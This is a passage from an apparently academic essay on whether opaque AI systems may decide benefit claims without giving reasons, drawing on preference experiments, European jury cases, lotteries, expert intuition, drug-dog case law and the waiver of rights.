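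The most informative recent experiment varies accuracy and procedure separately. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether applicants would get a meaningful explanation, whether they could appeal to a human, and whether a human or the AI made the decision. The figures below show how much each change raised the chance that someone chose a system.

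| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI help | 27.2 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants get an explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues warn that these effects are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another. The effects average strong preferences with weak ones, and the experiment presented every feature as free. They therefore do not show that an explanation is worth about nine percentage points of wrongful rejections. If it were, that would easily justify using the interpretable score in the benefits example, where the first decisions differ by only three points.

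Job seekers valued appeals about the same at every error rate, and the same was true of explanations. If they had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues think this fits the idea that people value fair procedure partly for its own sake, although applicants may instead have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many errors. If procedure has this separate value, counting only the people who stay refused after appeals underestimates what applicants lose without reasons.

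### What preferences can show about legitimacy

An average can also hide the views of the people a decision affects most. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI system should decide benefit claims. The experiment did not offer explanations. Claimants were about six points less willing than other people to let the AI decide, on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the experimenters paid British participants for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve their guesses. An agency that used a national poll to choose its threshold could therefore go against the wishes of the people it serves, while most voters believed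 those people agreed.

Preferences for a procedure do not show why people want it, either. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants paid a 30% tax on their earnings to fund organisations on a list. They could pay extra for a say in which organisations received the money, and they paid more when they would have more influence. Most participants correctly expected others to choose recipients they liked too, so Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred, rather than for the sake of participating. Some people who ask for explanations may similarly want a better chance of being paid. If so, a sufficiently accurate system might satisfy them without giving any reasons.

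Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, but they can indirectly help to settle whether power is rightful. They show how much of a burden people find it to go without reasons, which matters if rightfulness depends on what they could reasonably reject. The citizens' juries show this better than a survey slider does because the jurors heard evidence and had to answer one another's arguments. But 36 volunteers have no authority to set the rules for everyone else, and even a unanimous jury could be wrong about what the agency owes a claimant who disagrees.

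People's behavior is no more reliable than their stated views as a guide to whether they support AI decisions. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of the job seekers they studied doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it. An employer that measured support by counting applications would have counted them as supporters. A benefits agency would be even more likely to make this mistake, because people who need the money cannot apply anywhere else.

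## Juries, lotteries and other legitimate decisions made without reasons

People accepted some important decisions made without stated reasons long before agencies used software. Juries convict defendants, presidents refuse pardons, and supreme courts turn away most cases without explaining why. If these decisions are legitimate, the argument against opaque systems has a problem. Decision-makers may not owe reasons for every consequential decision, which would defeat the first premise, or something else may satisfy the duty to give them, which would defeat the fourth. The benefits agency could then ask why its system should have to meet a stricter standard than a jury.

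### Juries and the right to understand a verdict

Before deliberating, Belgian jurors used to be told that the law did not require them to explain how they reached their verdict. They had to answer only one question: "Are you inwardly convinced?" In *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether a man convicted in this way had received a fair trial.

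Richard Taxquet stood trial with seven other people for murdering a Belgian politician in 1991 and trying to murder the politician's partner. After more than two months, the jury answered 32 questions. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether it was premeditated, and they had the same wording as the questions about the other defendants. The jury answered yes to all four, and he received a twenty-year sentence.

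The judges held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, because this protects against arbitrary convictions. A court should therefore look at the whole trial for safeguards that can make up for the missing reasons. These include the presiding judge's guidance to the jurors, precise questions whose answers show what the jurors found, and the chance to appeal. In the earlier French trial of Maurice Papon, for example, the jury had answered 768 questions, which the European judges thought was detailed enough.

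Taxquet could not tell from the jury's four short answers what part the jurors thought he had played or which evidence had persuaded them. He did not know whether they had relied on an anonymous informer whom his lawyers never got to question, and he could appeal only on points of law. All seventeen judges found the trial unfair. One of them, Sverre Erik Jebens, added that a general duty to give reasons would undermine the jury system. He also doubted that reasons written by professional judges who had not taken part in the deliberations would reflect what the jurors thought.

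Six years later, the same test divided the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). Geneviève Lhermitte admitted killing her five children, so the main issue was whether she had been responsible for her actions. Three psychiatrists first reported that severe depression and anxiety had impaired her judgment without destroying it. During the trial, her own psychiatrist produced two letters she had written to him in the weeks before the killings. The three experts then examined her again and unanimously concluded that she had been unable to control her actions. The jury still convicted her, and she received a life sentence.

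She lost by ten votes to seven. The majority noted that her responsibility had been a central issue throughout the trial and that a guilty verdict meant the jurors thought she was responsible. The jurors had also deliberated on her sentence with three professional judges, and the resulting judgment mentioned her determination and cold-bloodedness. The majority thought all this allowed her to understand the verdict.

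The seven dissenters pointed out that the prosecution had written the indictment before the experts changed their minds, so the indictment could not explain why the jurors had rejected the new report. They also refused to look for the jury's reasons in documents drafted by judges who had not attended its deliberations on guilt. The Belgian government had suggested that the jurors might have decided before they heard the new report. The dissenters thought this explanation was likely and should have counted in Lhermitte's favour.

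The dissenters seem to have the better argument. Lhermitte knew the jurors had found her responsible, but not why they disagreed with all three psychiatrists, who also knew how she had carried out the killings. The reference to cold-bloodedness is a bit like the official's letter citing the physiotherapist, in that it could support the decision, but nobody can tell whether it led the jurors to that decision.

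These cases weaken the fourth premise more than the first. Even the majority accepted that Lhermitte was entitled to understand her conviction. The judges disagreed about whether she could gain that understanding from the rest of the trial when the jurors had given no reasons.

Belgium and France have since begun to require reasons for verdicts. A Belgian law of 2009 required the professional judges and the jury to write down the main reasons together after the verdict. Since 2016 the judges have also joined the discussion of guilt, though only the jurors vote. A French law of 2011 requires a judge to set out the main evidence that persuaded the court to convict. The European judges later accepted a single page of bullet points under that law, so an adequate statement of reasons can be short.

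In *G 344/2016-19* (2017), Austria's Constitutional Court (VfGH) upheld jury verdicts given without reasons. It relied on the detailed questions that jurors answer, the legal instruction they receive, the right to appeal, and a short note of the majority's considerations, which the accused can read. But the note may not help much. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1994), had held that jurors need to write only keywords, that the note is there so the judges can check whether the jurors misunderstood the questions, and that inadequate reasons in it can never invalidate a verdict. The OGH (1995) then held that nobody could reasonably expect lay judges to write out their reasons.

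English juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, and the judge Lord Devlin called the jury "the oracle deprived of the right of being ambiguous". Coen and Doak (2017), in *Embedding Explained Jury Verdicts in the English Criminal Trial*, describe several possible origins of this silence. Early jurors often knew the facts of the case, and people believed that God guided their verdicts. Secrecy protects jurors from pressure. Jurors may also decide partly by a feel for the case that they cannot put into words, as experts sometimes do. Silence makes it easier for them to acquit someone when they think the law is too harsh.

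Coen and Doak think that juries should explain their verdicts, as English magistrates already must when they convict. They object that the safeguards in *Taxquet* show what the jurors had to decide, but not why they decided as they did. They propose that a trained lay facilitator chair the deliberations and draft an explanation. An opponent of opaque AI could therefore accept the comparison with juries and conclude that juries should change too.

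### Why a lottery needs no reason for the individual result

In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more low-income adults in its public health insurance programme. Almost 90,000 people put their names on a list, and the state drew names at random. The people it selected could apply, and officials then checked whether they were eligible.

Someone who lost the lottery could ask why the state had used one, and officials could answer that there were not enough places. But they could not give a reason why she lost and her neighbour won, because there wasn't one. If two people have equally good claims, any reason for preferring one would be false or irrelevant.

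The political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are useful because they keep out bad reasons, such as bribery and prejudice. A review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the "sanitizing effect". A lottery also keeps out good reasons, so Oregon's draw could not give priority to people who urgently needed treatment. Stone considers a lottery appropriate when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

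Spiekermann (2021) argues that people who lose a lottery need a reason to accept the outcome, and that an equal chance beforehand is not enough. The result must also have been one that could easily have gone the other way. Suppose officials gave a place to one of two people according to whether the millionth digit of pi was odd or even. If nobody had looked it up, each person might think she had an equal chance. But the digit could not have been different, so the loser could not easily have won.

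### Votes, pardons and refusals to hear a case

Voters do not have to explain their choices, and the secret ballot protects them from pressure to do so. A group may also have no single reason to give. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) shows that this can happen whenever three or more people decide a question that has at least two parts. Suppose a claimant must prove that there was a contract and that the other side broke it. One judge thinks the claimant has proved both, another accepts only the contract, and a third accepts only the breach. Two of the three judges think the claimant should lose, even though a majority accepts each part of the case.

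Votes usually settle who holds office or what the law is, and nobody is entitled to win an election. Votes are harder to defend when they decide what happens to a particular person. In 2000 the Swiss town of Emmen held a secret ballot on applications for citizenship. Voters approved some Italian families and rejected applicants from the former Yugoslavia. In 2003 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld a complaint of discrimination. In a related case, the court held that towns could not decide such applications by ballot, because a rejected applicant is entitled to reasons and voters cannot supply them.

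Pardons concern particular people, but officials grant them as mercy, not because the prisoner has a right to one. In *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), a prisoner serving a life sentence wanted to know why the board would not shorten it. The board had granted about three-quarters of such requests. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to reasons, because state law gave him no right to a shorter sentence, however often the board had shortened other prisoners' sentences.

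Prisoners have no right to mercy, but officials may still not be free to decide however they like. In a 1998 case about clemency, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that a court might intervene if an official decided by flipping a coin. Perhaps a prisoner who is not owed reasons is still owed somebody's attention to his case. Under Austrian law, jurors' job is to judge and they have no right to show mercy, so the defence of unexplained pardons does not cover their verdicts.

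The US Supreme Court receives thousands of requests a year to review other courts' rulings, hears fewer than a hundred, and seldom explains its refusals. It treats a refusal as expressing no view on whether the lower court was right, since it may refuse a case, for example, because the case raises no wider legal question. People who request review have usually had at least one ruling already, often with reasons.

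A refusal is harder to defend without reasons if it reflects a judgment about the merits. Austria's Constitutional Court (VfGH) can decline an application that lacks a sufficient prospect of success. Its *G 295/2016 ua* (2016) states this power in standard wording. The applicant learns that the judges thought the application was weak, and may reasonably want to know why.

### Why it is sometimes wise to give no reasons

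People often obey a court because it has ruled, whether or not its arguments persuade them. Schauer, in *The Questions of Authority*, describes this as a central feature of law. Schauer's later article, *Giving Reasons* (1995), explains why officials with such authority might sometimes prefer not to give reasons for their decisions. A reason is more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the decision-maker, at least provisionally, to treating other cases the same way.

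Suppose the agency tells the woman with the bad back that it refused her claim because she can stand for an hour. It should then refuse other people who can stand for an hour, unless it can point to a relevant difference. The reason given for a decision also affects how other cases should be decided. *Why Reasons Matter*, a post on a legal blog, asks whether a town that bans public nudity should also ban nude statues. The answer depends on why the town objects to nudity.

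Officials may therefore do well to give no reasons when they are confident about a case but not about the rule behind it. A judge facing a new kind of dispute might see who should win without knowing how to decide similar cases later. Judges who agree on the result but not on the reason could do harm by signing a vague compromise that later courts have to follow. A trial judge who has to rule on dozens of objections in an afternoon may not have time to choose reasons carefully.

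None of this helps the agency much. It has decided thousands of similar claims, so it should have some idea of the rule it wants to follow. Using an opaque system also doesn't leave the agency free to decide later claims differently. If engineers train the system once and then freeze it, it will normally treat identical files the same way, so the agency has committed itself to a general rule without anyone knowing what it is.

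### Whether these defences work for a benefits system

These practices suggest five conditions that might make it acceptable to give no reasons. No practice clearly meets all of them.

| Decision | Good reasons for the procedure | Equals decide | No claim to judge what the person is owed | Appeal or earlier hearing | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict | Yes | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
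| Lottery | Yes | Nobody decides | Yes | Not usually | Varies |
| Vote for an office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later elections | No |
| Refusal of a pardon | Yes | No | Yes | Earlier trial | Varies |
| High court's refusal to hear a case | Yes | No | In the US, yes | Earlier ruling | No |
| Opaque benefits system | Yes | No | No | If the agency offers one | No |

It can't be enough that the agency has good *reasons for the procedure*, even though its system is faster and makes fewer mistakes than its officials did. Belgium also had good reasons for using juries, including the wish to involve citizens in justice, and Taxquet still won his case.

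The lottery defence applies only when a decision implies nothing about merit. When Oregon drew names, it did not imply that the losers were less deserving. But the agency is telling the woman with the bad back that she does not qualify. If that is true, something about her condition makes it so, and she can ask what. The agency cannot say she was unlucky, because the case for using the system is that it separates valid claims from invalid ones better than chance or officials would. Her refusal also fails Spiekermann's test, because the system would have refused the same file every time, even though she may not have known what it would decide.

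Pardons and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals differ from her case in the same way. She is claiming money that the law gives to anyone who meets its conditions, whereas a prisoner who asks for mercy is not claiming a right to it.

Jurors do judge what the accused deserves in law, so the agency's best comparison is with a jury. But jurors are the accused's equals. In *Taxquet* the Belgian government argued that jurors represent the people and that the jury's composition is the main protection against arbitrary justice. Jurors might also face a jury themselves one day, and they give up their power when the trial ends. A benefits system has no comparable relationship with claimants, and it goes on deciding claims. A prejudiced jury can do terrible harm to one defendant, but a system that misreads notes about relapses could wrongly refuse everybody who has had one.

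The agency might reply that equality does not matter if claimants can understand their refusals well enough to satisfy the *Taxquet* test. A system that produced only the word "refused" would fail, because the claimant would know even less than Taxquet did. But the agency could have the system answer precise questions, such as whether she can stand for twenty minutes and whether her condition has changed since March. A published rule would then turn the answers into a decision. If the system answered that nothing had changed since March, she would know to send evidence of her relapse. The 768 answers helped to explain Papon's conviction in a similar way.

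*Lhermitte* shows why such a list may not be enough. If a claim depends on whether the claimant can stand for twenty minutes, she cannot tell from the answer "yes" why the system gave more weight to the physiotherapist than to her doctor. The majority in *Lhermitte* might tolerate this if other parts of the process made the answer understandable. But Lhermitte had a ten-day hearing at which she heard the evidence and her lawyer could dispute it. A claimant who applies by post has no comparable hearing, and the system may rely on patterns in her file that nobody would think to discuss.

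An appeal could make up for some of this, depending on what the reviewer does. Coen and Doak explain that when someone challenges an English jury's verdicts as inconsistent, appeal judges let the verdicts stand if they can think of a rational way the jury could have reached them. A tribunal that reviewed the system's refusals this way would uphold any refusal for which it could think of a reason, even if that reason had played no part in the decision. So someone has to decide the claim afresh and give the claimant the reasons for the new decision.

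*Rarity* makes juries easier to defend because a state can provide lawyers, hearings and detailed questions for a few serious trials. But rarity alone cannot justify withholding reasons. In both Belgian cases, the European judges said that fair-trial rights matter most when the penalties are heaviest. An agency that refuses thousands of claims a year cannot claim that its decisions are rare, and it is unlikely to give each claimant a ten-day hearing.

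The jury defence therefore fails for a system that only announces refusals. It might work for one that answers precise questions, as long as the claimant can see the evidence and get a fresh decision from a person. But the agency would then be giving her many of the reasons it wanted to avoid providing.

A decision made without reasons is easier to justify when it benefits the person concerned. A defendant whom a jury acquits or a prisoner who receives a pardon rarely needs to know why. The agency could let its system grant claims without giving reasons, as the health insurer does. Other people may still want to know why some claimants succeeded, especially if the system favours one nationality over another, as the voters in Emmen did. Regular audits could detect a pattern like that even if nobody could explain the individual grants.

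## Trusting experts who cannot say how they know

The benefits agency could also appeal to the way people treat experts. Patients trust a good doctor who senses that something is wrong before she can say what it is, and they would be foolish to ignore her until she could explain herself. If her record is a good enough reason to trust her, a system with a better record would seem to deserve at least as much trust. The argument has three premises:

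1. People may rely on an expert who cannot put her skill into words, if she has been right often enough.
2. Some AI systems have been right more often than the experts at the same task.
3. No difference between the experts and the systems affects whether people may rely on them.

Therefore people may rely on those systems.

The argument depends on a *track-record warrant*, which justifies relying on a source because it has been right often enough, even if we don't know how it works. If such a warrant can take the place of reasons, the case for excluding opaque systems fails, because its fourth premise is that nothing except giving reasons satisfies the duty to give them.

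### Skill that nobody can put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described *tacit knowledge* in 1966 by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the floor soon collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. He could not explain why he gave the order and put it down to a sixth sense.

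The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that most of the knowledge people *can* put into words also rests on trust. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. His argument helps the agency less than Polanyi's does. Each part of the experiment had someone who could defend it, so the reasons existed even though no one person had them all. Nobody can supply the reasons behind an opaque system's decisions or the lieutenant's sixth sense.

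Intuition can also be badly wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting intuition's failures, concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuitive judgment is right. They argued that such a judgment deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular in this sense, but long-term political forecasting is not.

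Many people who make consequential decisions get little useful feedback. *Expertise*, a set of course notes, points out that recruiters rarely see how the people they choose perform and that judges do not quickly learn how their parole decisions turned out. A benefits officer also gets little feedback, because a claimant she wrongly refuses may never appeal. The precedent of the trusted expert therefore covers the lieutenant but may not cover the officials whom the agency's system replaced.

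An AI system can get far more practice than any official, since engineers can train it on millions of past cases. But Larrick and Feiler stress in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback must be accurate as well as immediate. If the only answers available for training are assessors' past decisions, the system may learn their mistakes along with their skill.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

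Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Alex John London's 2019 argument against insisting on explainable AI in medicine rests partly on such cases. London adds that a doctor who adapts a treatment to an unusual patient often relies on associations that nobody else can inspect.

Plausible explanations have even harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. London concludes that when people know little about the causes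 of a disease, testing whether a treatment works matters more than explaining why it should.

London thinks that accuracy alone is not enough, and that regulators should limit each system to tasks on which researchers have tested it, while hospitals keep checking it. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ratings were accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care might have turned away some of the patients at greatest risk.

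This argument is harder to apply to the disability claim, because London defends opaque systems in fields where people have not yet discovered the underlying causes, whereas legislators wrote the benefit rule themselves.

### What makes an algorithm reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general theory called *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could accept a reliable system's recommended dose of chemotherapy without knowing how the system calculated it. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools offer a better basis for trust, because each tool is another algorithm that the doctor would need a reason to trust. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues,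 by contrast, that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate.

An algorithm needs more than a good score on past cases to be reliable in this demanding sense. Durán and Jongsma look for several *reliability indicators*. Engineers should check the system's results against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether those results merely reflect a quirk of the model. The methods behind the system should have a history of success, and experts should have judged the system sound.

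In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else. It was right about 95% of the time. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that this accuracy does not justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

The same network shows that a record from one setting may mean little in another. About 40% of the photos showed people whom the police wanted or a court had convicted. Suppose the network really is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are criminals. It will correctly flag 95 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 residents, so about five in six of the people it flags will be innocent.

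Durán's objection goes beyond this arithmetic because it relies on expert knowledge that faces are not evidence of crime. That comes close to asking whether the system has good reasons. To meet such a standard, the benefits agency would have to find out at least roughly what its system responds to, so reliabilism would reduce the need for explanation less than it first seemed to.

### Records that go out of date

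Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change over the years as they take in new data. An algorithm can also become inaccurate when the world changes. In their example, a system correctly learns that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancer. After the factory closes, the system keeps overestimating how serious cancers in the area are, so some patients have operations they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because they rarely find out what would have happened without the operation. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

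Engineers can update the system, but this causes a problem that Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls *update opacity*. Suppose a doctor enters the same facts about two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets different diagnoses. She can't tell why the answer changed, and the newer one is not necessarily better. If the benefits agency never updates its system, the system's track record gradually becomes a worse guide to how well it handles current claims, but if the agency does update it, the agency is relying partly on the track record of a different system.

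The record also depends on which cases people count. Hatherley notes that a system might be more reliable than doctors across a population but less reliable in one community or for one disease. For a claimant with a rare back condition, the agency may have only a few comparable files.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say their list of indicators was never meant to be complete and that trust comes in degrees. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and AI, and its indicators include practices that let people contest, audit and correct a system over time. Durán and Jongsma also want doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This safeguard is sensible for now but would be less useful with a superhuman system, because some of the system's best judgments might look unreasonable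 to a doctor.

### A hunch, a dog and an imagined machine

Institutions do not always trust experts who cannot explain their judgments, as American search law shows. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective with 39 years in the police saw two men take turns peering into a shop window about a dozen times. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them and patted them down for weapons. He could not say exactly why he had first noticed them, but the US Supreme Court upheld the search because he could describe what he saw next. It said that officers need "specific and articulable facts" and may not act on "inarticulate hunches", a rule that applies even to experienced officers.

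Yet the same court lets police act on the judgment of a dog, which cannot articulate anything. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a German shepherd named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but found ingredients for methamphetamine. Aldo signalled again at a later stop, and the officer found nothing of interest. The court unanimously held that Aldo's training and test results had given the officer "probable cause" for the first search. Probable cause is a stricter standard than the one the detective had to meet.

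Florida's highest court had wanted records of how often the dog was wrong on patrol. The US Supreme Court thought controlled tests were better evidence, because the people who run them know where the drugs are. On patrol, officers seldom search cars that a dog ignores, so they don't discover what it missed. The benefits agency has similar trouble spotting wrongful refusals, but it cannot easily run a controlled test, because in difficult cases it can compare the system's answers only with its senior assessors' opinions.

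Aldo's alert also gave the officer a reason he could tell Harris, which was that the dog had smelled drugs. People can understand or dispute that reason without knowing how a dog's brain recognises methamphetamine. A defendant can argue that the training was too lax, that the handler cued the dog, or that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. An officer whose hunches had been right eight times in ten would also have a record, but nobody would know whether he was responding to drivers' nervousness or their race.

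*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) asks whether police could search a car because a model that is 80% accurate predicts that it contains drugs. Courts have consistently found that such statistical evidence, when it comes from people, is not specific enough to the individual suspect. This seems inconsistent with *Harris*, since a dog's test results are also statistics. *Probable Cause Pluralism* argues that different kinds of suspicion call for different tests, which could reconcile such rulings.

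Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a machine that detects crime accurately but does not explain how. He argues that its output could not justify a search, because the police must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to scrutinise that explanation. He says that judging depends more on prudence than on intelligence. His argument does not assume that machines are unintelligent, which he calls a weak objection that progress will eventually overtake.

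In a reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst agrees that probable cause involves explanation as well as probability. But he thinks that the imaginary device hides flaws in the argument about machines, and that policy should reflect how machines really work. The example also assumes that the machine is accurate. Real police would have to prove that, and defendants would need a chance to challenge the proof, as Harris's lawyer could have challenged Aldo's training.

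### How AI systems differ from trusted experts

Experts who cannot explain a judgment at first can often say more when someone questions them. When Klein interviewed the fire lieutenant, the two worked out that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet for a small kitchen blaze. Other firefighters could learn from their explanation. Hatherley notes that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system cannot question its reasoning as she would a colleague's. A language model would answer her questions, but its answers might not describe how it actually reached its conclusion.

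Testing the outputs would not settle the matter either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that match a natural phenomenon in every possible case. Only one works the way the phenomenon does, but both count as perfectly reliable. Similarly, even if the agency's system matched the senior assessors' decisions on every file, the agency could not assume that it reached them for the same reasons.

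People also know roughly how a doctor might go wrong, because they too get tired or cling to a first impression. They can usually assume that she wants her patients to recover. An AI system can make stranger mistakes, such as misreading an image because the lighting has changed. Its training may also have rewarded something slightly different from what its users want.

Experts also answer for their mistakes. Lang (2022), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, explains that malpractice law generally compares a doctor's conduct with a reasonable professional's, but that reasonable use is hard to define for a system nobody understands. An injured patient may therefore struggle to show that anyone was at fault. Lang thinks a legal right to explanation would probably make things worse. Durán and Jongsma are less worried about responsibility, because doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners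 whose workings they could not fully explain.

A further difference is that experts do not all make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, each official gets 10 claims in 100 wrong and the system gets 2 wrong. If three officials vote on every claim and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 in 100. With five officials, it falls to about 1 in 100. Five identical copies of the system would still get 2 in 100 wrong, because they would all fail on the same claims. Real officials share training and prejudices, so a panel would do worse than this calculation implies. But a claimant who wants a second opinion still has more to gain from another person than from another copy. Copies can drift apart if different offices retrain them on local data, as Hatherley points out, but then a claimant's result may depend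 on where she lives.

These differences do not rule out trusting an opaque system. Aldo has no human mind, cannot answer questions and bears no responsibility, yet it can be reasonable to believe his alert. But the differences do mean that a system's record needs more support than an expert's does, such as regular testing and an organisation that answers for the system's mistakes.

### Believing a judgment and imposing it

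Even an excellent record may justify believing a judgment but not imposing it on someone, a distinction Durán and Jongsma draw themselves. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so its reliability cannot settle which is right. Véliz and colleagues warn that when a system recommends a treatment instead of estimating a risk, its recommendation may contain hidden judgments about how much pain a longer life is worth.

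Most experts only give advice. A patient can act on an unexplained diagnosis, ask another doctor or do nothing, but the woman with the bad back cannot set aside the agency's refusal. Buijsman compares the case for relying on accurate systems to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, but a trial also lets the accused hear and answer the evidence, and a court that skipped this step could hardly defend itself by citing its accuracy.

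An example adapted from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen shows the difference between the two kinds of warrant. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 20 bought tickets. If you pick a spectator at random, you can be 98% confident that he didn't pay. It would still seem wrong to fine him on that basis. The benefits system has better evidence, because it uses the claimant's own file. But the claimant doesn't know which part of her file she needs to respond to, whereas the spectator at least knows that a ticket would clear him.

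How strong a warrant must be also depends on what it is used to justify. Aldo's alert was enough to justify opening a truck, but a conviction would have needed evidence of a crime. A benefits system's track record might likewise justify sending a file to an official for a closer look. If she finds nothing against the claimant, the system's output may still give her grounds for suspicion, but not for deciding against the claimant, just as the police could not have charged Harris solely on the basis of Aldo's alert at an empty truck.

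## Whether a person can give up the right to reasons

A person's agreement might justify subjecting her to an unexplained judgment, even if the system's good track record does not. Suppose the benefits agency let the woman with the bad back choose between an official who gives reasons and a more accurate system that gives none. If she chose the system, she would have little ground to complain later about not getting reasons.

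A person *waives* a right when she voluntarily releases someone from a duty he owes her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains waiver using terms from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a *claim* when somebody owes her a duty, and a *power* when she can change her own or other people's claims and duties. Someone who invites a neighbour into her house uses a power to release him from his duty to keep out. She also has an *immunity*, which means nobody else can waive her claim for her. The same immunity would prevent a majority from voting away a claimant's right to reasons.

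### Two theories of what rights are for

*Will theorists* think a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". On this view, every right includes a power to waive it, so a person with a right to reasons can give it up.

*Interest theorists* think rights exist to make their holders better off. *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* quotes Matthew Kramer's version of this view. Kramer holds that someone can have a right without being able to waive it. The usual example is the right not to be enslaved, which is hard to explain on the will theory.

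Under the will theory, a waiver is valid only if the right-holder chooses it freely. A government could still ban opaque systems even for claimants who want them, but a will theorist would have to justify the ban on grounds other than those claimants' right to reasons.

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interests, which leaves open whether they can waive it. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan combines the interest and will theories of rights, proposing that a right gives its holder as much control over the corresponding duty as serves her interests. This seems to suit the right to reasons. A patient may benefit if she can give up reasons in return for a better diagnosis, while a claimant may be safer if she cannot waive them, because the agency then has nothing to gain by pressing her to do so. Vredenburgh is concerned with hierarchical institutions that people cannot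 avoid, and these are also the institutions best able to apply such pressure.

### The patient who wants the better diagnosis

Suppose a scan shows a shadow on a woman's lung. Her hospital can assess it with a points score that her doctor can explain, which misses 6 cancers in 100, or with an opaque system that misses 2. (These figures are invented.) She chooses the opaque system and tells the doctor that she can live without knowing why it reaches its answer. The argument that the hospital may respect her choice has three premises:

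1. The hospital owes its duty to explain the diagnosis to her and to nobody else.
2. A competent person may release someone from a duty owed only to her if she knows what she is giving up and has a reasonable alternative.
3. She is competent, knows what she is giving up and has a reasonable alternative.

Therefore the hospital does not wrong her by giving her a diagnosis without reasons.

This case favours waiver because she can still refuse treatment or ask for a biopsy, and she would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If she has cancer, forcing an explanation on her would triple the chance that it is missed. Lang warns that doctors who fear being sued may avoid unexplainable systems and so deprive patients of better care. A clear waiver might reassure them a little, although a patient who gives up her right to reasons does not thereby give up her right to sue for negligence.

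### Waivers that already exist

Medicine already lets patients give up a similar right. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Lisbon says a patient may ask not to be informed, unless someone else's life depends on the patient being told. For example, a man with a family history of an incurable disease can decline to hear his test result.

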